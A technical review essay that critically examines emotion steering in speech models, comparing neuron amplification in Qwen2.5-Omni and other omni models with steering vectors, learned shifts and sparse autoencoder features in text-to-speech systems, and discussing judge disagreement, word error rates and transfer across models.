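Kimi-Audio gained 7.65 points under one judge, the best result in the table, but only 1.19 under another, slightly less than the 1.52 that neurons chosen by firing rate achieved under that same judge. Emotional wording probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since the model's text hardly changed. The abstract claims emotion-specific gains across all three models, but the evidence is good for only one, unclear for Kimi-Audio and absent for MiniCPM-o.

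### Where the angry examples came from

It is unclear how Zhao and colleagues could have found 50 angry conversions by Qwen2.5-Omni to select neurons from, and the same is true for other emotions and models. The next table gives the expected number of successes under each judge, calculated by applying the success rates from the test to the 1,200 recordings available for selection. These numbers don't account for conversions that the check on the words would remove.

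| Requested emotion | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 2 / 131 | 45 / 155 | 127 / 192 |
| Happy | 545 / 122 | 26 / 64 | 475 / 94 |
| Sad | 626 / 259 | 28 / 118 | 515 / 383 |
| Surprise | 32 / 61 | 1 / 42 | 86 / 80 |

The paper's description suggests that emotion2vec+large did the filtering. If so, MiniCPM-o had fewer than 50 examples of every emotion and perhaps only one of surprise, which would be enough to explain its null result. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the effects were much clearer with 20 or 50 successes per emotion than with ten, and the unwanted effects on other emotions shrank further with 100.

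The results for anger in Qwen2.5-Omni suggest otherwise. They hold up well on new speakers, and I doubt that two examples could have produced them. Perhaps Qwen3-Omni-30B did the filtering after all. If so, its evaluation of the finished conversions isn't independent, because the neurons come from examples that had already passed its filter, and the +1.19 from emotion2vec+large would be the fairer figure for Kimi-Audio. Zhao and colleagues could settle this by publishing the number of successes for each model and emotion.

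### More gain, and many more wrong words

On Qwen2.5-Omni, a larger gain produces more of the requested emotion. The last column is the increase in word error rate divided by the increase in matches under emotion2vec+large.

| Gain (α) | Self-effect | Change in word error rate | Extra word errors per point of emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.78 / +0.37 | +0.33 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | +2.00 / +1.13 | +1.67 | 0.8 |
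| 1 | +4.27 / +3.60 | +10.65 | 2.5 |
| 2 | +8.89 / +20.67 | +184.65 | 20.8 |

So the first condition holds, at least for the average. Each doubling of the gain from 0.5 upwards roughly doubles the effect under the first judge. This linear response is consistent with findings in text models. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga) reports a linear relationship between the activation of single neurons and the model's output that holds well beyond small changes.

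But the number of matches doesn't measure the strength of an emotion. It counts the clips that cross the judge's threshold, so it could rise without any voice becoming gradually angrier. Someone who wants a slightly sad voice would need intensity ratings for the same sentence at several gains. *EmoShift* (2026), a text-to-speech system, comes closer to controlling intensity. It learns a vector for each emotion, and scaling the vector varies the intensity while the emotion stays recognisable, according to the paper.

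As the gain increases, word errors rise much faster than the emotional effect. At a gain of 2, the word error rate reaches 203.65%. Substitutions and deletions can't exceed 100%, so the speech model must be adding at least as many words as the original sentence contains. These extra words also cast doubt on the study's largest improvement, +20.67 points under Qwen3-Omni-30B. Between gains of 1 and 2, the effect doubles under the sound-based judge but grows almost sixfold under the judge that can process words, possibly because the speech model started to say emotional things.

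Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer a reason why small interventions are such good value. They studied steering with a fixed vector, which researchers multiply by a strength α and add to the model's internal state. For a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, they proved that the average prediction error (the cross-entropy, CE) grows with the square of the strength when α is small:

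ΔCE(α) ≈ c · α², with c ≥ 0

The error has no linear term in α because training has already brought it to its lowest point, where the slope is zero. The probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve, so near α = 0 the benefit is roughly proportional to α, while the damage is roughly proportional to α². The damage per unit of benefit therefore grows with α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same U-shaped error curve in eleven language models and concluded that steering always reduces general performance.

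The first rows of the table roughly match the theory, although word errors in speech differ from prediction errors on text, and doubling a neuron's gate differs from adding a fixed vector. At higher gains, word errors grow faster than α², perhaps because one wrong word changes what the model says next.

### What the word error rate misses

The word error rate comes from the model's text, so it misses errors that occur only in the audio. Amplification could cause such errors in Qwen2.5-Omni because it changes the internal vectors that the Talker receives along with the text.

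UTMOS doesn't close this gap, because a fluent wrong sentence sounds as natural as the right one. When the word error rate passed 200%, the naturalness score fell only from 4.00 to 3.91. Zhao and colleagues take the stable score as evidence that the model drifts from the meaning of the sentence rather than producing gibberish, which seems right. They could run a speech recogniser on the audio to find out which words the model produces. They could do the same for the unmodified model, since recognisers also make more mistakes on emotional speech.

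The average word error rate doesn't show how many clips got worse. If a model answers a five-word sentence with a 30-word refusal, that clip can have a word error rate of 600%. The increase of 10.65 points at a gain of 1 could therefore come from fewer than 2% of the clips going completely wrong, or from small changes in half of them. Small changes in many clips would be the worse problem, because a user could detect a few obvious failures and generate those clips again. The share of clips that pass the study's limit of 0.15 would distinguish the two cases.

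Zhao and colleagues also don't report how often amplification produces the right emotion while preserving the words. They use this criterion to select neurons, but their reported gains count only emotion. Suppose that 25 of 100 conversions have the right emotion and 20 of those also keep the words. If amplification changes these numbers to 29 and 19, the table will show a gain of four points even though the user has one fewer usable clip. This could easily happen on Qwen2.5-Omni, where emotion accuracy and word errors rise together.

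### Turning up an instruction

The cross-effects on Qwen2.5-Omni are close to zero, which Zhao and colleagues read as specificity. But when they instruct the model to sound happy and amplify the sadness neurons, they report only whether the voice still sounds happy, not whether it sounds sad.

If the sadness neurons controlled the voice, amplifying them should counteract the instruction and make happy conversions rarer. On average, amplifying them made hardly any difference. The neurons may be too weak to counteract the instruction, or they may only help when the model is already instructed to sound sad.

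The second possibility fits the way Zhao and colleagues selected the neurons. They compared activity between conversions with different instructions, so a neuron that fires whenever the instruction contains the word "sad" would score well. Doubling its activity would be similar to emphasizing the instruction. This might be useful, but it would be an odd form of control, since the user could write a better instruction instead. The obvious test is to ask the model to repeat the sentence without mentioning emotion, amplify each set of neurons in turn, and count which emotions the judges hear.

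Specificity also depends on how many neurons the experimenters amplify. At a selection rate of 0.1%, the effects were weak. At 1%, amplifying the happiness neurons raised the success of sad conversions by 4.4 points, as much as the average self-effect at the usual rate of 0.5%.

### Other interventions and other places

Zhao and colleagues also tried adding a constant to the gates and setting a minimum value for them, with strengths chosen to be roughly comparable. Both methods helped with sadness, but neither gave consistent gains across the four emotions. Unlike scaling, both also affect neurons that are barely active. Scaling appears to work better, which again suggests that the neurons strengthen emotional expression the model is already producing.

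Deactivating the neurons made the requested emotion rarer, which is evidence that the model uses them when it speaks. This is probably the clearest causal result in the study. For anger, this result depends entirely on the second judge, because under emotion2vec+large the rate could fall by at most 0.13 points.

Most of Qwen2.5-Omni's selected neurons are in the middle of the decoder, in about layers 11 to 15. In Kimi-Audio they are later, mainly in layers 19 to 22, and in MiniCPM-o, which has 36 layers, they are more spread out. The neurons in the recognition study clustered in the first layer and in layers 6 to 8 and 19 to 22. The same model may therefore rely on different neurons to recognize anger than to express it.

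The speech-synthesis module of Qwen2.5-Omni, presumably the Talker, gave no such results. Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole procedure there, and the contrastive margin's self-effect was +0.12 / −0.42, no better than the +0.52 / +0.02 for random neurons. They call these interventions largely inert and also cite the stable word error rate as evidence. Three of the five sets left the rate at exactly 19.00%, and the other two moved it by about 0.2 points. This stability isn't evidence that the interventions are inert, because the synthesis module works on text that the Thinker has already written.

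The emotion scores come from the audio, so the null result holds for the one model and one gain tested. Steering the Talker may still be possible. *CoCoEmo* (2026) steers text-to-speech systems that have a language module followed by a flow-matching module, and attributes most of the emotional tone to the language module. That module turns text into speech tokens, which is closer to the Talker's job than to the Thinker's. The neurons may have been the wrong target for steering the Talker, or the gain may have been too low.

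### From averages to single recordings

A listening test provides the best evidence that people can hear the difference. Twenty listeners each heard 100 pairs of clips from Qwen2.5-Omni, 25 for each emotion. One clip in each pair came from the unmodified model and the other from the same model with that emotion's neurons amplified twofold. The listeners chose the clip that better matched a named emotion, or said they couldn't decide.

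On average, the amplified clip won 62% of the comparisons and lost 27%, with 11% undecided. It won most often for happiness (69%) and least often for anger (54%). The 2,000 answers cover only 100 pairs, so they aren't independent. But even if we count each pair once, 62 wins against 27 losses is 3.7 standard deviations from an even split, so the overall preference is solid. The 25 pairs per emotion are too few to rank the emotions reliably.

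The listeners' task was easier than the automatic test, which may be why their preference of 62% to 27% seems far larger than the four-point gain in the automatic scores. A clip could win by sounding slightly less neutral than the other, even if no one would call it angry. The listeners also had no reason to penalise changed words, so an emotional paraphrase might well have won. A third clip with random neurons doubled would have shown how much any disturbance of the model changes preferences.

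The 27% loss rate could mean that amplification weakens the emotion in about a quarter of the recordings. It could also result from listeners guessing in 54% of the comparisons, since half of those guesses would be losses even if no recording had become worse. The answers for each pair would show which explanation is right, because real losses would be concentrated in certain pairs.

The automatic scores have the same problem. A net gain of 256 matches in 6,000 attempts could be 256 improvements and no failures, or 856 improvements and 600 failures. The difference matters to anyone who uses the control on a single recording.

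Such failures are common when researchers steer text models with vectors. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) measured the effect on each input separately and found that, in many of its datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. One trivial cause was that the models were easier to steer towards some answer labels than others, such as "A" rather than "B", even though the examples used to build the vectors contained both equally often.

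Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven types of prompt for building the vectors. All seven had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. Steering was more effective when the differences in activity between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. Zhao and colleagues could check this for speech by comparing the neurons' activity in angry and neutral versions of each sentence. If the difference changes a lot from one sentence to the next, amplifying the same neurons by the same amount every time is unlikely to be reliable.

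The best gain may also vary between recordings. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, as the strength increases, the probability of most words related to the target rises and then falls, and the strength at which it peaks depends on the context. A gain that suits one sentence may therefore be too weak or too strong for another.

These failure rates are for vectors, and we can't assume they hold for neurons. But amplifying neurons also caused errors in the recognition study, where it turned at least 40 of Kimi-Audio's correct answers into wrong ones.

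### New speakers and new models

Of the four emotions, only anger transferred well to unseen speakers. Its gain in Qwen2.5-Omni was about as large with two new speakers as with the familiar ones. Surprise still improved, but by less. Sadness dropped noticeably, and happiness had a small gain with familiar speakers and none, or a slight loss, with new ones.

The two groups of recordings are less separate than their labels suggest. A quarter of the "seen" test recordings come from two speakers who played no part in selecting the neurons, which makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. The unseen speakers read all 350 sentences, including the 200 used for selection. A test with both new speakers and new sentences would be harder. Two speakers are also very few, and "speaker" here means the model's input voice. The study doesn't measure whether the converted speech still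 sounds like the same person, which most users of voice conversion would want.

Steering methods are known to transfer poorly between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 text models from 14 families, whereas the original studies had used only a few. One of the methods, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the predictions of different layers. It clearly helped the first Llama models, which the original DoLa study had used, but did little for most of the others and made some slightly worse.

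The other two methods are meant to replace examples in the prompt. To get antonyms from a model, for instance, a user would normally show it a few pairs, such as "hot, cold". A function vector condenses such examples into the average output of a few attention heads, and a task vector is a copy of the internal state at one layer. Da Silva and colleagues inserted these vectors into the models on 11 tasks and compared the accuracy with that of the same model given five examples in the prompt. The table shows the share of model–task combinations that reached a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

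| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Da Silva and colleagues chose the best settings after seeing the results, so even the results in the middle row are optimistic. They compared the models' architectures and found no pattern that explains which models respond.

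The results on MiniCPM-o may partly reflect settings chosen for a different model. Zhao and colleagues explored the selection rate, the number of examples and the gain on Qwen2.5-Omni, then used the same settings for the other two models. A search on the model itself more than doubled the share of function vectors that reached 90%, so a higher gain or a larger set might work on MiniCPM-o. Some models in the study by Da Silva and colleagues also needed far more components than others. For naming capitals, the function vector in Mistral 7B had no effect until it included 128 attention heads, an eighth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. MiniCPM-o's emotion neurons are spread over more layers than Qwen2.5-Omni's, so selecting 0.5% of neurons may be too few.

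Another possible reason is that MiniCPM-o rarely expresses emotion without intervention. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that vectors generalise best when the model shows the behaviour without steering. This should apply even more to amplification, which multiplies the neurons' existing activations. MiniCPM-o had the lowest scores of the three models before the intervention and the smallest gains after it.

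Small sets of neurons can control a text model's behavior. In *Role-Sensitive Neurons*, Huang, Hsu and colleagues studied models prompted to play a role. They identified about 0.5% of the neurons, the same share as in the speech studies, and describe them as a gain control for the model's willingness to commit to an answer when it is allowed to abstain. Roles mostly changed this willingness rather than the model's knowledge. Emotion in speech may be harder to control, because the model has to sustain it through a whole sentence without changing the choice of words.

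### Mixing emotions

Nobody has yet shown that the effects of different sets of emotion neurons can be combined. The conversion study amplifies only one set at a time. In the recognition study, amplifying several sets at once gave little or no improvement, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the effects don't simply add together.

Researchers who steer text-to-speech with vectors have gone further. *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) mixes emotions with a weighted sum:

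v_mix = Σ p_e · v_e

Here v_e is the vector for emotion e, and the proportions p_e add up to 1. For a voice that is 70% happy and 30% surprised, the experimenter adds 0.7 times the happy vector and 0.3 times the surprised vector. The method then scales the internal state back to its original size, so that a large addition doesn't overwhelm the other information in it.

The equivalent for neurons would be to give the happiness neurons a gain of 0.7α and the surprise neurons a gain of 0.3α. The contrastive margin makes this easy to set up, because it never assigns a neuron to two emotions. The sets could still interfere, since a change in layer 11 affects the neurons in layer 15. An experimenter could amplify each set alone, then both together, and check whether the happiness and surprise intensity ratings from the combined run match those from the separate runs. A gain of 0.5 or less would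 be sensible, since the speech keeps most of its words in that range.

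## Neurons compared with directions and sparse features

In their conversion study, Zhao and colleagues selected one set of neurons from conversions that a classifier had accepted and another from conversions that human listeners had accepted. The two sets overlapped by only about a fifth, yet both make Qwen2.5-Omni's speech more emotional. Perhaps the particular neurons don't matter much, and the effect depends on the vector they jointly add to the residual stream. If so, an experimenter could add the vector directly, as several other groups have done with emotion in speech.

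### Different neurons, similar effects

The average Jaccard similarity of 0.118 is 47 times the value expected by chance, but about 2,100 of the 2,652 neurons in each set are not in the other. The table shows what happened when Zhao and colleagues doubled the activations of each version. The figures are again percentage points, with emotion2vec+large first and Qwen3-Omni-30B second.

| Examples accepted by | Self-effect | Cross-effect | Change in word error rate |
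|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | +4.27 / +3.60 | +0.34 / −0.05 | +10.65 |
| Human listeners | +3.15 / +2.92 | +0.62 / +0.11 | +5.56 |

The listeners' version has a somewhat smaller effect and causes about half as many extra word errors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that human listeners preferentially kept conversions with faithful wording. But turning down the gain on the classifier's version would also reduce both the effect and the word errors. Judging by its results at gains of 0.5 and 1, it would match the listeners' +3.15 under emotion2vec+large while adding five or six points of word errors, the same as the listeners' version. Under the second judge, the same calculation suggests it would add about eight points, so the listeners' version may have a small real advantage.

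The two versions also have similar distributions across layers, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.021 (0 would mean identical distributions). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the neurons for all four emotions tend to cluster in the middle of Qwen2.5-Omni's decoder. The divergence between the happiness and surprise sets might be just as low, but the paper doesn't report it.

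### How different neurons can add the same vector

Amplifying a set of neurons changes the stream by α times the sum of their contributions, g_n · v_n · w_n. Suppose that each contribution has a small part in a common direction d, of length 1, and a larger part e_n that is peculiar to the neuron:

contribution of neuron n = s · d + e_n

If the e_n point in unrelated directions and have length ε, they partly cancel when added up. The common part of the sum grows in proportion to the number of neurons, k, while the rest grows only with its square root. For two sets of k neurons with no members in common, the cosine of the angle between their sums is then roughly

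cos = 1 / (1 + ε² / (k · s²))

A cosine of 1 means the two sums point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. If the common part is a tenth as long as the peculiar part, two single neurons have a cosine of about 0.01, so they look unrelated. The cosine rises to 0.5 for two sets of 100 neurons and to 0.95 for two sets of 2,100, which is about the number that the classifier's and the listeners' versions don't share.

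This would explain why the effect is fairly stable even though the selection can be very unstable. A selector that misses most of the relevant neurons can still find enough of them for the common part to dominate. But a common part may not exist. The contrastive margin doesn't depend on v_n or w_n, so it could also select neurons that respond to the same emotion but write in unrelated directions or cancel each other.

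There are at least two other explanations. The roughly 550 shared neurons could produce most of the effect, with the others contributing little. Or the two versions could write in different directions that later layers convert into the same tone of voice. Four measurements would help to tell these apart:

1. Run both versions on the same recordings with the same instruction, and record the vector that each adds at every layer.
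2. Subtract the average over all four emotions from each vector. Otherwise, a part that every set has in common, such as a general response to being told to change the voice, could make unrelated sets look alike.
3. Compare the cosine between the two versions for sadness with the cosine between the sadness and anger sets, and with the cosine between random sets that are equally active.
4. Leave every neuron alone and add only the average sadness vector. Then amplify the neurons again, but remove the part of the change that lies along that vector.

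If the vector alone makes the voice sadder by the same amount, and the neurons have no effect without it, the choice of neurons matters only through the vector they add. If the neurons still work better than their average vector, the likely reason is that their contributions vary from token to token, while a fixed vector adds the same thing at every token.

### Steering with an average difference

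The simplest way to get a vector for an emotion is to subtract averages:

u = mean(activations with emotional speech) − mean(activations with neutral speech)

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *EmoSteer-TTS*, did this in the text-to-speech models F5-TTS, E2-TTS and CosyVoice2. These models speak a given text in the voice of a reference recording. They produce the spectrogram by flow matching, which refines random noise in steps (32 in F5-TTS). To compute the differences, Xie and colleagues collected 6,900 English and Chinese recordings with clear emotional expression from 11 corpora.

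The activations are a sequence of vectors, one for each position in time, and so is the difference between the averages. To find the positions that matter, Xie and colleagues test each position's difference by adding it at every position while the model speaks, then use emotion2vec to estimate the probability that the speech expresses the target emotion. They combine the differences from the 200 best positions into one vector, giving more weight to those with higher probabilities. The weights hardly differ, though, because each is proportional to e^p, where p is a probability between 0 and 1, so the largest can be at most about 2.7 times the smallest.

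The resulting vector ŝ changes each internal state x as follows:

x_new = (x + α · ŝ) · ‖x‖ / ‖x + α · ŝ‖

The fraction scales the state back to its original length. Emotion similarity is the average cosine between the output and real emotional recordings, measured with emotion2vec and SenseVoice. With α = 2, the effects on 100 neutral recordings were as follows:

| Model | Emotion similarity | Word error rate | Speaker similarity |
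|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS, unsteered | 0.055 | 2.14 | 0.66 |
| F5-TTS, steered | 0.275 | 2.79 | 0.64 |
| E2-TTS, unsteered | 0.065 | 2.71 | 0.64 |
| E2-TTS, steered | 0.280 | 3.28 | 0.59 |

The emotional effect is large. Xie and colleagues transcribed the audio and found that the word error rate rose by about 0.6 points. SenseVoice gave very similar scores to emotion2vec, which had also helped to choose the vectors, so the result doesn't depend on a quirk of emotion2vec. On recordings from two other collections, emotion similarity stayed between 0.255 and 0.265 for all three models. The speech can become unintelligible at strengths of about 3.

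Xie and colleagues also claim that their method outperforms the state of the art, but this comparison is much weaker. They scored rival systems on demonstration clips published by those systems' developers, so the texts and voices differ. CosyVoice2 scored 0.255 when given a written description of the emotion to express, and 0.275 with steering. On these figures, steering did about as well as the written description.

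Directions have also been easier to combine than neurons. When Xie and colleagues added the vectors for sadness and surprise, emotion2vec gave the resulting speech an average probability of 0.28 for sadness and 0.42 for surprise. For fear and happiness, the averages were 0.22 and 0.33. These averages over many clips don't show that any single clip expresses both emotions, since some clips could have sounded sad and others surprised.

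### Learning the shift instead

*EmoShift* uses training to find the shift. Its authors describe it as a steering vector for each emotion, but the vector depends on the model's current state h:

h_new = h + α · ε · (h · W_e)

The system learns a matrix W_e for emotion e, and ε is fixed at 0.001. Doubling h doubles the shift, just as doubling the activations would in neuron amplification. The system is trained on 300 of the 350 English sentences in the Emotional Speech Database, which Zhao and colleagues also used.

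The base model, CosyVoice, produced the right emotion in 69.68% of cases according to emotion2vec. The learned shift raised accuracy to 74.26%, and the word error rate rose from 7.40% to 7.90%. Fine-tuning the whole model, which changes about 30 times as many parameters, left accuracy almost unchanged at 69.74%.

At α = 3, accuracy reached 75.94% with a word error rate of 11.60%. Most of the extra gain came from sadness and surprise, while accuracy on happiness fell back to its level without the shift. Listeners didn't reliably hear happiness as more intense at higher strengths either. When they were asked which of two versions was more intense, they chose the one with the higher strength in only 49% of the pairs for happiness, compared with 68% for surprise. At α = 4, accuracy dropped below that of the unmodified model. A single strength therefore doesn't suit all emotions, even after training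 on labelled examples of each.

### Adding a direction or setting it

A direction can be good and still fail because of how the experimenter applies it. Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, show this for a simpler property of speech. They played recordings at slow, normal and fast tempo to three text-to-speech models and took the direction v from the average slow state to the average fast one. Then they compared two rules for reaching a target rate:

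adding: h_new = h + k · Δ · v

setting: h_new = h + (k · Δ − s(h)) · v

Here k is the requested change, Δ is the size of one step, and s(h) measures how far the current state already lies along v. Adding moves the state by the same amount at every token. Setting moves it a lot when the speech is far from the target, stops when the speech reaches the target, and moves it back if the speech goes too far.

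At k = −2, which asks for much slower speech, the results for Qwen3-TTS were as follows.

| Rule | Words per second | Word error rate | Recordings that never ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.54 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Adding | 0.56 | 86.1% | 92% |
| Setting | 2.14 | 8.6% | 0% |

Adding also did worse in the other two models. Verdini and colleagues explain that the model continues from its own earlier output, so each addition shifts the starting point for the next. At moderate targets, the better rule depended on the model.

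Amplifying neurons differs from both rules because it increases a neuron's activation most when the neuron is already most active. This is nearly the opposite of setting a target, and it could be one reason word errors rise so steeply when Zhao and colleagues increase the gain from 1 to 2. Their clamping experiments don't test this explanation, because they only raised activations that were below a minimum and never lowered any.

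Verdini and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could tell slow from fast speech at nearly every layer of the three models, but steering worked only in a band of layers around the middle. The layer where a classifier best detects a property may therefore be one where steering can't change it.

Speaking rate is easier to isolate than emotion. Software can stretch or compress a recording with little effect on the voice or the words, so the direction reflects tempo and almost nothing else. When Verdini and colleagues sorted natural recordings into slow and fast ones instead, the gap between the two groups along the direction was six times smaller. No such tool can make a calm recording angry without changing anything else, so emotion directions and emotion neurons will both pick up some of the other differences between calm and angry recordings.

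### Six sparse features

A single direction mixes everything that differs between angry and neutral speech, such as pitch, loudness and tempo. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, tried to separate these ingredients. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an internal state x as a sum of a few active features:

x ≈ b + Σ z_j · d_j

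Each feature j has a fixed direction d_j of length 1 and an activation z_j, and b is a constant vector. Du and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 16 of IndexTTS2, a text-to-speech model whose first stage is a language model that produces speech tokens. Their autoencoder has 4,096 features, of which at most 32 are active at any token. The training data came from 56,000 generated utterances, made from 400 texts, each in seven emotions and 20 voices.

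To find features for anger, they generated the same text in the same voice twice, once with an angry recording as a style reference and once with a neutral one. A feature counts as active in a sentence if it is active at any token. Its score is the share of angry sentences in which it is active minus the share of neutral ones. The top six features all scored 1, so they were active in every angry sentence and in none of the matching neutral ones.

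This rule works for sparse features because they are off nearly all the time, but it would be useless for neurons. Even a neuron that fired at only 5% of positions, independently at each one, would fire at least once in 98% of sentences with 75 positions.

The perfect scores may not mean that the features represent anger. Only the style recording differs between the two versions of a sentence, so a feature that responds to something else in the angry recordings, such as their loudness or background noise, would also score 1. This would be a serious concern if Du and colleagues used only a few style recordings for each emotion. A test with style recordings from another corpus would settle the question.

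Steering adds the same amount α to each of the six features at every token. For comparison, Du and colleagues also steered with six random features and with the difference between average angry and average neutral states, using the same model and the same 100 pairs of sentences per emotion. No other study discussed here compares sparse features with a direction under equal conditions. The table shows how similar the steered speech was to the average emotion2vec embedding of real emotional recordings. The last two rows come from a separate test of other ways to choose features.

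| Steering vector | Anger | Happiness | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected features | 0.912 | 0.885 | 0.880 |
| Average difference | 0.910 | 0.879 | 0.876 |
| Random features | 0.892 | 0.813 | 0.858 |
| Features chosen by size of activation | 0.822 | 0.820 | 0.866 |
| Features chosen by counting tokens | 0.825 | 0.811 | 0.864 |

The selected features beat the average difference by between 0.002 and 0.006, which is too little to matter without error bars. Random features come close for anger and sadness, and for anger they score well above features chosen by two other sensible rules. Those rules may be bad, or a random draw of six features may vary too much to serve as a baseline. The comparison also has no row for the unsteered model, so it is hard to tell how far any of the vectors moved the speech.

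The listening test is more informative than the similarity scores. Twenty listeners rated, from 0 to 5, how accurately the speech expressed the emotion. They gave the selected features 3.22, the average difference 3.10 and the random features 1.82. They clearly heard that random features don't work, which the similarity scores hardly showed, but they heard little difference between the selected features and the average difference.

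Subtracting from the features instead of adding to them made emotional speech more neutral. The selected features again scored slightly better than the average difference for all three emotions, by 0.004 to 0.024. For sadness, random features did about as well as the selected ones, scoring 0.939 compared with 0.941.

A small difference between the two methods is what the mathematics would suggest. If the autoencoder reconstructs the state well, adding α to six features amounts to

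x_new ≈ x + α · (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_6)

The sum in brackets is one fixed vector. Du and colleagues derive this equation, but they contrast their method with steering along a single global direction. During generation, both methods add one direction to the state, and they differ only in how the experimenter finds it. The cosine between the two vectors would measure how different they are. If it is close to 1, the autoencoder is just a more complicated way of finding the average difference.

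At a high strength, speech produced with the selected features had a word error rate of 0.57%, compared with 2.86% for the average difference. This could be a real advantage, since the average difference may contain information unrelated to emotion. But Du and colleagues don't report how emotional the speech was in that test, so the features might have caused fewer errors only because they had a weaker effect.

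### What the features add

Sparse features let an experimenter turn up one feature at a time and listen to the result. Du and colleagues did this with one emotion-related feature. It raised average pitch by 23 Hz, from 168 to 191, and loudness by 16%, but didn't significantly change duration. The pitch increase, about two semitones, is easy to hear. Excited or happy speech also has higher pitch, so the feature might be closer to "raised voice" than to anger. Knowing this, an experimenter can decide whether to include the feature.

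The number of features needed seems to vary by emotion. A single feature was enough to move speech steadily towards happiness, while anger and sadness benefited from using three or six. The top six features for the three emotions didn't overlap. Du and colleagues also found the expected response to anger features in a second model, LLaSA.

However, they don't report whether the anger features also make speech sound happier or sadder. Both speech-neuron studies measured such cross-effects. Without those measurements, a feature that makes any voice more excited could be mistaken for an anger feature. The lack of overlap between the sets doesn't rule this out, because different features can change a voice in the same way, just as different neurons can.

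Others have begun to use sparse features for speech too. Verdini and colleagues cite a system that uses them to control speaking rate, and Du and colleagues cite work that links features of audio-compression models to pitch, loudness and timbre.

### Which results can be compared

No study of emotion in speech has compared amplified neurons with a direction or with sparse features on the same model. The table lists what each study changed, how it measured emotion, and what it tested on the same model.

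| Study | What it changes | Model | Measure of emotion | Alternatives on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2,652 neurons | Qwen2.5-Omni | Share of clips with the right label | Other neuron sets and interventions |
| Xie and colleagues | Average difference | F5-TTS, E2-TTS, CosyVoice2 | Similarity to emotional recordings | No steering |
| *EmoShift* | Learned shift | CosyVoice | Share of clips with the right label | Fine-tuning |
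| Du and colleagues | Six sparse features | IndexTTS2 | Similarity to an average embedding | Average difference, random features |

*EmoShift* and the neuron study both use the Emotional Speech Database and emotion2vec, but their tasks differ too much for a fair comparison of their results. Each method adds between four and five points of emotion accuracy, but *EmoShift*'s learned shift adds 0.5 points of word errors and the neurons add 10.65. *EmoShift* uses CosyVoice, which receives the text it has to speak, while the neuron study uses Qwen2.5-Omni, which has to work out the words from a recording and repeat them. *EmoShift* also trained on thousands of emotional recordings and measured word errors in the audio, whereas the neuron study measured them in the model's own text.

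Du and colleagues' similarity score of 0.91, compared with 0.28 in the other study, doesn't mean that their speech was more emotional. They compared each clip with an average embedding, which is usually closer to a clip than another single recording is.

Verdini and colleagues use a procedure that would allow a fair comparison. They find the strength at which each rule achieves the same effect, such as speech that is 25% faster, and then compare the damage. For emotion, an experimenter could use the same successful conversions in Qwen2.5-Omni to build a neuron set, an average-difference vector and a set of sparse features. The experimenter could adjust each until the voice matched the requested emotion in, say, five more clips out of 100, then transcribe the audio and count the wrong words. If the neuron set produced fewer wrong words than the average-difference vector, that would be good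 evidence that the neurons matter individually.

### The case for neurons and the case against

The main argument against using neurons is that several concepts can share the same neuron (superposition), so amplifying it disturbs all of them. Sparse features were meant to solve this problem, and far fewer of them seem to be needed, with six features for an emotion compared with 2,652 neurons.

The two numbers measure different things, because each feature's direction can involve all 1,280 values of the internal state in IndexTTS2. The autoencoder also needs about 10.5 million trained parameters to define its features, while a set of neurons needs no training. The neurons' contributions add up exactly to the output of the feed-forward block, but the autoencoder's reconstruction is incomplete. In the study by Du and colleagues, the normalised reconstruction error was 0.129, so the features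 missed roughly an eighth of the variation in the states. If the missing part contains information about an emotion, no choice of features can capture that information.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also offers evidence that neurons are a better unit than superposition would suggest. It claims that the parts of a model that carry out a task can be a small number of neurons. One reason to expect this is that the gating function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons preferred axes. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so rotating its directions and the weights together would not change what the model computes.

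Arora and colleagues ranked both neurons and sparse features in Llama-3.1-8B in their work on Matryoshka attribution. They gave the autoencoder's reconstruction error a separate score to measure how much a task depends on what the features miss. Their method scored highest on the main metric for both neurons and features. This is evidence for the ranking method, but it doesn't show whether neurons or features are the better unit, because the metric keeps a given percentage of the components, and 1% of the neurons isn't the same number of units as 1% of the features.

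Directions have another weakness, which an invented example illustrates. Suppose coordinate A of the stream is 1 for angry voices and 0 for calm ones, but later layers ignore it. Coordinate B is always 0 in ordinary use, but raising it would make the model answer "angry". The model recognises anger in some other way.

The direction halfway between A and B is (0.71, 0.71). Angry voices score 0.71 along it and calm voices score 0, so it detects anger perfectly. If an experimenter gives a calm voice the angry score along this direction, its state changes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Because B has risen, the model answers "angry". The direction therefore passes both a correlation test and an intervention test, although the model normally uses neither coordinate to recognise anger. Testing the coordinates separately reveals the mistake, since changing A does nothing and B is the same in angry and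 calm voices.

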